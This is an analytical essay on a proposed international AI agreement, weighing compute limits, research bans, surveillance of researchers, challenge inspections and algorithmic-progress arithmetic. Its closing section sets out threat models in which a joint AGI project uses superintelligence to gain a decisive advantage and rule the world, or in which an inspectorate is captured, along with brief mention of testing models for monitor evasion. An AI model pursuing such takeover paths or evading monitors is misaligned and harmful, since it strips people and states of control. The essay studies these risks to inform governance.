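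Even the narrower definition would be hard to apply. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and tested it mainly on translation between English, German and French. An official reading their proposal might well have classified it as an application, yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven. Safety research raises a similar problem, since training models on human feedback came partly from safety researchers and also made chatbots much more useful. The agreement is meant to give such researchers time, so a division that banned everything with a useful side effect would defeat that purpose.

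The draft would require every government to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. The graduate student in the earlier example, who discovers how to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute, would presumably report the discovery there and then keep quiet about it. But the draft doesn't say that people who report themselves will escape punishment. It should, because a student who fears prison has a good reason to hide the result or sell it. Scher and colleagues expect that penalties may have to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that states could explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

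### Secret from birth

American law has a precedent for banning the spread of an idea. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" unless the government decided that publication was safe. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document.

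In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government tried to enforce the rule against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. On 9 March a federal court in Wisconsin temporarily stopped publication, and later that month Judge Robert Warren replaced the order with a preliminary injunction. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* reports his reasoning that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

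American courts are usually very reluctant to stop a publication in advance, but one did so in this case because the possible harm was so great. The argument for a ban on AI research also rests on how great the possible harm is, so researchers who expect the US constitution to protect them from a ban may be too confident, at least if judges come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone.

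*The United States vs. The Progressive* reprints statements in which scientists said that the secret's basic idea took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and that a panel of experts might well conclude that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents. Other newspapers then published the information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The Supreme Court never ruled, so nobody knows whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment's protection of freedom of speech and of the press.

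The precedent therefore offers some legal support for a research ban but little reason to think one would work in practice. Nuclear weapons research took place mostly in government laboratories from the start, whereas AI researchers have published their methods and code for decades. A leak would also do more damage, because someone who learns a better training method can try it on any chips within reach, while someone who learns how a hydrogen bomb works still needs plutonium and a factory. Scher and colleagues also mention the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists accepted voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments on recombinant DNA. Such guidelines restrict freedom much less than a ban, but they depend on researchers agreeing about the danger, and AI researchers disagree about it.

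### Watching the researchers

Chip limits cannot enforce the research ban by themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later paper by the draft's first author, Aaron Scher, examines the alternatives. It cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those methods took less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity to develop. That is half the draft's limit, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. The chip rules would still help, because testing an idea at full scale takes far more compute and is easier to notice. For small experiments, inspectors would have to rely on what they could learn about the people involved.

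Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring fields. The technical body could track where these people worked and place auditors inside risky organisations. The sister text also provides for monitoring their "whereabouts". Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that around 70,000 people attend the top conferences. These people are a tiny share of humanity, but each would lose some privacy because of what they know, without being suspected of an offence.

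To protect a person being interviewed, their home country may send someone to oversee the interview. This guards against misconduct by foreign officials, but it could also defeat the interview's purpose. A Chinese engineer who knows about a secret state project is unlikely to describe it to an American with a Chinese official in the room, and an American engineer in the reverse position would have similar doubts. This oversight also does not protect people from their own governments. The article on interviews doesn't mention a lawyer or a right to remain silent.

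Scher lists 28 possible ways to check on a research ban, but says some may prove undesirable. They include polygraph tests, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers, review of papers before publication, and secure offices where phones are banned. International inspectors might also search homes and files with a warrant from an international judge accepted by the host country. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse such methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

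The most intrusive methods don't seem to be the most useful. In a rough weighing of costs and benefits, Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects, and lie detection and stings last. For known companies, Scher's top option is an AI system that reads their code and reports only possible violations, so that human inspectors see very little. The system would have to resist tampering, and the inspectors would need to know that the company had shown it all the code. If those problems can be solved, an authority could probably leave most researchers' phones and private lives alone and still catch many violations.

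Under one of Scher's options, inspectors could require automatic screening of everything users type into AI systems, and everything the systems answer, to detect the use of AI for banned research. This would affect far more people than just researchers. A student asking for help with a machine-learning assignment, for example, could set off an alarm. Many AI companies already screen conversations for other forbidden uses, so the technical change would be small. But this screening would be for an international authority, and it would give strong assurance only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster.

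This kind of screening may become more important than interviews. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any human experts, leaving fewer people for inspectors to question or colleagues to report. As Scher says, monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring scientists, but inspectors who monitor a system while it answers a person's questions are also monitoring that person.

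### Whistleblowers

The whistleblower rules are the part of the draft that most clearly gives individuals more freedom. They cover employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers who in good faith report hidden chips, secret training or false declarations. Governments may not prosecute, imprison or harass them, companies may not sack or blacklist them, and a confidentiality contract cannot stop them from speaking to the authority. Whistleblowers can report anonymously, and members must offer them and their families asylum and help them travel safely.

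These rules would protect people against their own governments, which few arms-control treaties do. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protection. But someone in a secret military laboratory would have to escape before asylum could help, and a government already cheating on the agreement would probably be willing to punish an informer too.

Scher and colleagues are wary of paying for information, because it could look like bribing people to betray their countries. Scher is more open to payment in the later paper and points to an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would probably bring in more tips, including false ones about rivals, so an authority that offered rewards would need to check each tip carefully before searching anyone.

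### Surprise inspections

Under the draft, a credible report of dangerous activity can lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that the government may never have declared. Once the Executive Council has agreed unanimously, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from another member state may inspect any person or vehicle leaving the site. Both the host country and the country that requested the inspection must approve the team, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

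The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Article IX lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither country involved may vote. This gives small states a power over large ones that they would lack under the MIRI draft, which would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself.

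The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives more protection to people at the site. One of its annexes, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, exempts people leaving the site and their private cars from inspection. The team must use the least intrusive effective methods, and it can't include anyone from either of the countries concerned. The host has to allow as much access as it can within its constitution's rules on property and searches. The MIRI draft's article on challenge inspections doesn't mention constitutional rights.

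The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also has stronger confidentiality protections than the MIRI draft. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the OPCW may demand only the minimum information it needs. The OPCW says a Confidentiality Commission can settle disputes over leaked secrets. The MIRI draft requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information but sets up no comparable commission, so a company whose code ended up with a competitor would have to depend on its government to take up the matter.

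American law shows how international inspections can work under a constitution that protects people from unreasonable searches. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the owner of a chemical plant may refuse to admit inspectors "for any reason or no reason", and the government then has to ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine visit, the judge issues an administrative warrant if the plant is on the list of declared sites and the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure, even if nobody suspects the owner of a violation. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires evidence of a probable violation and an exact description of what the inspectors will search.

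Much the same system could work for AI. Routine warrants would suit a declared data centre, whose owner knows that inspections come with the business. A judge would have to see evidence before inspectors searched a student's flat. That could be awkward if the evidence came from Chinese intelligence, which might not want to tell an American court how it was obtained, and if the draft's 24-hour limit was about to expire. Still, these difficulties seem manageable, and they are minor compared with the benefit of keeping inspectors out of people's homes unless there is a good reason to enter.

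Other American protections would be harder to reconcile with an AI agreement. Inspectors may not examine research or personnel data unless the Convention requires it. Inspectors at a chemical plant can often do without such data, but in an AI laboratory it is most of the evidence. The U.S. Code also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. According to Scher, no member has a right to refuse the Convention's challenge inspections, so Congress seems to have kept a right that the treaty took away. If China claimed the same right under an AI agreement, the United States could not inspect the sites it worried about most.

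The Chemical Weapons Convention's methods for protecting secrets suit chemicals better than computers. A host may cover up computers and log them off to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and inspectors can still sample soil or air. But an AI inspector needs to see what the computers have been doing. The Convention also lets a host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours, and deleting files takes much less time than cleaning a chemical plant.

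Nobody knows how well the arrangement would hold up in a real dispute. Scher notes that no state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection, so the American warrant rules for such inspections have never been tested. The Convention is stronger evidence that countries will agree to surprise inspections than that they will let inspectors in.

### States that stay out

A country that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, because members normally could not sell it these goods. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell a non-member any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in modern phones. Non-members could still rent monitored computing from a member, though Scher and colleagues suggest cutting this off too if necessary. The threat of these restrictions would probably persuade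 many reluctant governments to join, but much of the harm would fall on the citizens of any country that still refused.

If trade restrictions failed, the draft would authorise what it calls protective actions. Any member with credible evidence that someone inside or outside the agreement is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Members would promise not to retaliate against a country that acted within the rules.

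The definitions make this power broad, because training above the limits without permission automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Suppose Brazil stays out of the agreement and trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Members could apparently treat the run as grounds for action, even if the model was for weather forecasts or tax advice. Under ordinary treaty law, an agreement doesn't bind states that have not accepted it. The draft relies instead on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is far from an armed attack.

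The draft does limit when and how a state may attack. Force has to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the state may not use it to take territory or change a government. The attacker has to protect civilians where practical and state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards, though its first members would be the countries most able to carry one out. Sanctions and diplomacy have to come first except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", and a government that believes superintelligence is close will consider almost any situation time-sensitive.

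Scher and colleagues argue that countries already carry out such attacks without permission. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Written conditions might make attacks rarer by telling governments what to avoid and giving critics a standard to hold attackers to. But they would also give attackers a legal argument they now lack. On balance, written conditions seem better than none between members, who have agreed to them, but much harder to justify against a country that hasn't.

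A case involving chemical weapons suggests that states may use force even when they could demand an inspection. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, an American-led coalition bombed sites in Syria, which was a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. The procedure had existed for more than twenty years, and any of the governments involved could have used it.

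## Why the area under watch tends to grow

A limit on compute is an indirect limit on what AI can do. Algorithmic progress, which includes improvements in a model's design, data or training method, lets developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute limit permits more capable AI every year. To hold the permitted capability steady, an authority has to lower the limit and therefore watch smaller computers.

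### The arithmetic

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. If it takes C(0) today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

The MIRI draft uses g = 3, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of about 6.

The 16 H100s that the draft lets people keep undeclared would need about two years to reach its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and a single H100 would need about 32 years. Scher and colleagues assume a fast, low-precision number format and chips running at half their top speed. The table shows how long the same chips would need to train an equally capable model as algorithms improve.

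| Years of progress | 16 H100s, g = 3 | 16 H100s, g = 6 | One H100, g = 3 | One H100, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 32 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months | 10.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days | 3.6 years | 11 months |
| 3 | 27 days | 3.4 days | 14 months | 54 days |

A single H100 could do the job in one year once g^t reaches 32, which takes about 3.2 years of progress at g = 3 and 1.9 years at g = 6.

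A model of this size would not be alarming in itself, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below the level at which they expect danger, given the algorithms of mid-2025. The same calculation is more worrying for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, roughly the frontier in 2026. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would need about 32 years to train one today, but after 3.2 or 1.9 years of progress it too could finish within a year. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

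By the same formula, the allowance of 16 chips would have to shrink to a single H100 after 2.5 years at g = 3, or after 1.5 years at g = 6, to give the same assurance. If the trend held, the equivalent allowance in December 2026, nearly a year and a half after mid-2025, would already be about three H100s at the slower rate and barely more than one at the faster. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down to 8. Halving it would make up for less than eight months of growth at the slower rate and less than five at the faster.

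### How fast algorithms improve

The estimate of 6 is much less certain than it looks in the table. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 benchmark results from 179 models into a single capability score. They assumed that a model's score equals k log F + b, where F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of its algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models within three Llama families, since each family used one training recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

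Taken separately, though, the three families give factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. At 1, the authority would never have to tighten anything. At 50, after three years of progress, 16 H100s could do two years' work in about eight minutes, which is hard to take seriously. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the family that gave 20 but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got about 9. For planning, anything from 3 to 10 seems defensible, and an authority that fixed its inspection budget assuming 3 could fall badly behind.

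Newer evidence comes from inside Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on how the company's models had improved, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to a Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. A developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

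Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The two claims are compatible because the final run now needs little compute, while working out how to do it still needs a lot. Someone who obtained the finished method could skip most of that research, so a leak could be worth more to a secret project than a lorryload of chips.

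The day after Kaplan's article, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong called it really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He pointed out that Anthropic had spoken of most of its models, not all, and guessed that the strongest had used around 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's reply seems right about the present, since sixteen H100s would need two centuries to perform even 10^26 FLOP. But it offers little reassurance about an agreement that is supposed to last for decades.

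California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier models their safety laws cover, a threshold that is already losing its meaning. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25. That tenfold cut would offset only about two years of progress at g = 3, or fifteen months at g = 6.

Progress could also speed up. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) could come as soon as 2027. He reasons that AI has begun to answer long-standing questions in mathematics one after another, and that deep learning also has simple ideas that people have overlooked for years. OpenAI's own measure of pretraining improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term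 investment in research and compute. 机器之心 cites an analysis by the evaluator METR that found no comparable acceleration in overall capability, so it is too early to conclude that g has already jumped. Still, a sudden jump would be worse for an inspectorate than steady progress at the same average rate, because inspectors would have no time to find the computers that had just become dangerous.

### Would progress continue?

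The table makes three doubtful assumptions: that g stays constant, that it is the same for small computers as for large ones, and that progress continues under a ban.

Many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale because they had too little data to test this. If efficiency on small machines only doubled each year, it would take five years of progress to shorten a training run on a single H100 from 32 years to one, and the case for watching home computers would be much less urgent.

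On the other hand, Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn partly from the output of a stronger model. The draft would still let people use existing models, so a secret project could train on their output and might then need less compute than the formula implies.

Whether progress would continue under a ban matters most. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where the labour can come from people or AI. If an agreement cut the compute available for experiments to a hundredth and left labour unchanged, progress would slow to about an eighth of its former speed. A g of 3 would fall to about 1.15, and it would take about 25 years for a single H100 to come within a year of the goal. A g of 6 would fall to about 1.25, and it would take about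 15 years.

These exponents are rough, and nobody has observed a cut that large. The result also fits poorly with the analysis that Scher cites, in which around half of the new methods behind two leading models took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. But the calculation suggests that limits on chips would slow research considerably even without a ban on research. That is a reason to begin with chip limits and keep any research ban narrow, at least until inspectors have some evidence of how much progress continues without one.

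No ban can push g below 1, because people do not unlearn a published training method. Even if the combined restrictions held g down to 1.2, a single H100 would reach the one-year mark after 19 years. Restrictions on research would only delay the spread of dangerous capability to small machines, and the underlying safety problem would have to be solved before the delay ran out.

### Smaller computers or less research

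When an authority's limits become less effective, it can extend its oversight to smaller machines, which reduces privacy, or try to stop the research that makes those machines dangerous, which restricts freedom of inquiry.

Chip tracking would begin with a mild rule already in the draft, which asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent so that nobody secretly assembles a large cluster from loose chips. Scher and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which owners would have to register every such chip and every sale, but decided against it. If the allowance were three chips instead of 16, that register would be hard to avoid. An animation studio with a rack of graphics cards would need to declare it, and might have to show inspectors what it was rendering.

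Suppose a good gaming computer has a tenth of the capacity of an H100. The allowance would shrink to the size of that computer after 4.6 years at g = 3, or 2.8 years at g = 6. Inspectors would then need some view of what millions of people were doing at home, though almost none of them would be interested in training AI. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers universal surveillance as a response to dangerous technology, with caveats. An AI authority could arrive at something like it through a series of small adjustments, each made only to keep an agreed limit effective. The draft's technical body can propose such adjustments as changes to a technical definition, and can temporarily make urgent ones itself.

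Scher and colleagues chose the second course largely to keep inspectors away from home computers. Their research ban would protect almost everyone's privacy, while some tens of thousands of researchers would lose theirs. Judged only by those numbers, the ban looks worthwhile, but it would also restrict the researchers' freedom of inquiry and deprive the public of some useful discoveries and much open discussion of how AI works.

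The bargain also depends on the ban working. If a banned method leaked, the authority would have restricted freedom of inquiry and would still be under pressure to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a big enough innovation could put the whole agreement at risk with little warning.

Governments could instead take all chips out of private hands. Their former owners would be monitored much less but would lose their property. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the existing chips and the factories that supply them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries plenty of time to respond. The researchers rejected this option because people would also lose the use of safe AI.

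According to backslashN, another proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithms, on the theory that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. That would preserve much of the freedom that a research ban takes away, but the monitored projects would have to make enough progress before unmonitored computers became dangerous. Another commenter in the thread, 2001zhaozhao, concluded from Anthropic's figures that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that its pause could not last as long.

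Extending monitoring to homes looks like the worst of these options. It would affect the most people and would probably fail against anyone who disconnected their computer from the internet. A narrow research ban is easier to defend, but only to someone who already thinks that AI trained on small machines could cause a catastrophe. If only models that need thousands of chips are dangerous, the authority could let its lowest limits become obsolete and concentrate on large data centres for many years.

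### Measuring the model instead

A better measure than compute might avoid this problem. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower loss usually means a more capable model, however much compute went into it, so the limit would not need to fall each year as algorithms improved.

Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. 机器之心 compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). A limit between those two losses would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers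 do not pay for low loss.

Kaplan would therefore combine loss with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's and could test models before release. An inspector would learn far more from these measures than from a count of operations. They are also more intrusive, since an evaluator who can see unreleased models and internal research will learn most of a company's secrets.

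Large companies can probably tolerate that, and several have asked for it. But such measures cannot replace the search for hidden clusters, because nobody can test a model without knowing that it exists. An authority that adopted them would inspect the large laboratories more closely and would still have to decide how small a laboratory to search for.

### Checks that reveal less

The most attractive way to make the choice less stark is to let inspectors learn only whether an owner is complying. Suppose a hospital runs an existing AI model on 40 H100s to read scans. An inspector needs to know that the chips are not training a new model, but does not need to see the scans. A chip with a suitable security mechanism could report only that it was running an approved program. A cryptographic proof could go further and show that a training run had stayed under its limit without revealing the code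 or the data.

Scher and colleagues want the members of their agreement to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms of this kind, which would let people use more chips with fewer inspections. In November 2025, however, they judged that remote reporting by chips and similar techniques were still at an early stage. They relied on a 2024 study from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, which estimated that mechanisms able to withstand covert attack by a competent state would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might be ready within months. More than a year after that study, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the more secure mechanisms were still two to five years away.

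Owners would then have to install the mechanisms. Scher and colleagues hope that retrofitting existing chips would take one to two years if the authority was already tracking them. On those figures, reliable checks could be in place between late 2028 and late 2032. Over the same three to seven years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of between 27 and about 2,200 at g = 3, and by much more at g = 6. The checks might well be ready in time for the data centres but too late for the smaller clusters that had become important by then.

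They also wouldn't remove the need to find the chips, because an owner whose chips the authority had never located could refuse to install the new software. A proof that one cluster obeyed the rules wouldn't show whether a second, hidden cluster did. And a proof about compute alone would become less reassuring each year, since better algorithms could produce a dangerous model within the compute limit. To be useful for long, the proof would also have to cover the training method, which is harder to specify and might require the owner to reveal more.

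Privacy would also depend on who controlled the mechanism. If a chip could report only fixed information about training, its owner would give up very little. But if the authority could remotely change what the chip reported, or switch it off, the same mechanism could help it censor or punish people. Manufacturers could eventually build such mechanisms into every new graphics card, which would make monitoring home computers far cheaper than sending inspectors. Since cost is one of the main things protecting homes now, the law would have to specify what the chips may report before they were widely installed.

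For large, declared data centres, these techniques still look well worth developing. They could protect the hospital's records from strangers and let companies keep more of their secrets. Governments could fund the work now without first agreeing to create an authority. The less secure versions would let inspectors and owners find practical problems while the stakes are lower.

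## How an authority could take over and become impossible to remove

A global AI authority could escape control in two ways. A joint AI project could build superintelligence first and use it to rule everyone else, including the countries that founded it. An inspectorate wouldn't have superintelligence, but its strongest members or its own officials could capture it and use its control over chips and information for other purposes. Capture could happen without the very rapid AI progress that a takeover by a joint project requires, and something like it has already happened to an international inspectorate.

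The extreme outcome would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. An inspectorate that dealt only with AI would not be one, because it could not set taxes or borders, but it could still become impossible to remove.

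### From joint project to world government

In their January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar explain how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. Their argument depends on all four of its premises being true.

MacAskill and Hadshar begin with control of the AI's instructions. Whoever builds AGI has to decide which rules it will follow, and who settles the matter when the rules are unclear or need changing. They think the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control how all the project's AI systems behave, including later ones. This premise requires alignment to work, because the board can't control an AI that ignores it, though people would hardly be freer under such an AI. The premise would also fail if the founders gave final authority to someone else. For instance, they could train the AI to refuse any order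 to coerce a member state, and require the consent of national parliaments to change that rule. This is probably the easiest of the four premises to make false deliberately, but only before the AI becomes powerful.

The next premise is an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation builds a better one, so that AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. How much power this gives the project depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how much the project can do without outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody can currently rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. Bottlenecks could prevent it. For example, if AI researchers need ever more chips for their experiments, they would have to wait for someone to build more factories.

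Superintelligence would then have to give the project a decisive advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to dominate the world. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build its own army very quickly and disarm every other military without bloodshed. They call this speculative. The hardest part may be the nuclear weapons of other states. A country with a few missiles on a submarine can deter a far richer and more advanced opponent, so the project would have to find the submarine, disable its missiles or persuade the country's government to give them up. A superintelligence might manage one of these, but having the best AI in the world doesn't guarantee it.

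Finally, the project could take over only if nobody stopped it in time. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, unless the project gave them a copy of its AI. But they would have to notice what was happening while their threats could still work. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can watch what it is doing and can take it over. A project run by governments has no stronger authority above it. A multilateral project may also have several armies behind it, members that control the whole chip supply chain, and fewer adversaries outside.

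Each country that joins a joint project leaves one fewer outsider able to stop it, a drawback of wide membership that supporters seldom mention. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the prospect of a world government could also lead the remaining outsiders to act rashly, by stealing the AI, taking shortcuts on safety in their own projects or attacking the data centres. They want outsiders to receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

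If each of the four premises had an even chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%. That would be a very high risk to run knowingly, but it is low enough that a small change in one premise, such as an early agreement on who controls the AI's instructions, could matter greatly.

### Would the members restrain each other?

MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a multilateral project to a national one, because members can oppose a partner that turns authoritarian. They illustrate this with a very simple model in which the leader of any one democracy has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would all have to cooperate, the chance that all four would try is 0.2^4, or 0.16%.

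The model treats the four leaders as independent, but the same war or economic crisis could tempt them all. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a crisis, and each leader has an 80% chance of being tempted during a crisis and about a 13% chance otherwise. Each leader's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all four are tempted together is about 4%, roughly 25 times higher than if they were independent.

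The model also assumes that no member can seize the project alone. If all the data centres were in one country, its leader might not need anyone's cooperation, and the chance of a seizure would be back to 20%. If each of the four members could seize the project alone, the chance that at least one would try would be 59%, and it would rise with each added member. So the location of the computers, and who can physically switch them off, may matter as much as the voting rules.

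### Capturing an inspectorate

An inspectorate's power comes from knowing where the chips are and deciding who may use them. Suppose Kenya votes against China in a trade dispute, and a Chinese inspector then takes eight months instead of three weeks to approve a Nairobi company's next training run. Since the MIRI draft sets no deadline and requires no reasons, the company could not prove that the delay was a punishment. Other governments would still notice, and might avoid voting against China.

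An inspectorate that could switch chips off remotely could make an even stronger threat. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) imagines AI companies large enough to launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country by cutting off applications it depends on. A captured authority could do the same to a country's hospitals and banks, and would probably claim to be enforcing the treaty.

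Scher and colleagues defend their draft partly by pointing out that governments already hold similar powers. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These examples show that a state can hold such powers without becoming a dictatorship. But American officials answer to courts, a free press and voters, who have exposed and sometimes stopped abuses. An international technical body would start with much weaker checks of this kind, or none.

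UN weapons inspections in Iraq show how a strong member can use an inspectorate for its own purposes. In January 1999 American officials said that American spies had worked undercover on the teams searching for Iraq's banned weapons. The United States only had to place a few people in the organisation, not control all of it. The affair badly damaged the inspectorate's credibility, and in December of that year the Security Council replaced it. The Council could do this because the inspectorate had no independent source of power and its founders could close it. An AI inspectorate would be fairly safe for the same reason, as long as its members could still turn its staff away and run their own data centres without its permission.

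Officials could also capture the body themselves. They could exaggerate dangers to keep their budgets, or grant exceptions to friendly companies. The research ban creates a more serious danger. The officials who decide which discoveries to ban would need to know about the most promising ones, so they could end up knowing more than anyone else about how to build superintelligence. They would have no chips, because the draft leaves these with their owners. But if they allied with a member that had large data centres, the member could supply the computing and the officials could keep inspectors away.

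The draft offers some protection against this, because distrust between the United States and China would make it hard for either to cheat alone. It would not protect anyone else if the two cooperated, for instance by allowing themselves a secret project while holding every other country to the limits.

The inspectorate could also lead openly to a joint project. Scher and colleagues list conditions under which the world might lift the restrictions, and one is the creation of a globally monitored AI development project. By then every other developer would have been under a ban for years, perhaps decades, so none could quickly catch up if the project misused its position. The delay would give people time to design better controls, as the researchers hope, but the existing council would probably have a large say in the design.

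### Nowhere to go and nothing to compare

Bad governments have often fallen, or improved, because other countries existed. Bostrom lists several ways this can happen: a stagnant state may lose ground to its competitors, other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, and those who stay may take a better-run society as a model for reform. None of these would work against a bad singleton, because there would be no independent states outside it.

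The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Governments that compete for people and capital have a reason to treat their citizens well, and when countries try different policies, people can see which work best. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government would have no other country to move to. Both oppose political centralisation but favour an open world economy, so their argument is not nationalist.

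A global AI authority would leave much of the competition between countries in place. A family could still move abroad for lower taxes, better schools or a freer press, but it couldn't find a country with different rules on AI. If the authority banned a line of research that would have led to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, no country would have tried it, and nobody could point to the patients it saved. Officials could sincerely believe for decades that they had prevented a catastrophe, and their critics would have little evidence to change their minds.

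Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies to reduce this danger. An AI authority could do this by letting countries choose their own rules wherever a mistake would hurt only themselves. But it couldn't give them that freedom over anything it believed could kill everyone, and its own mistakes would matter most in those cases.

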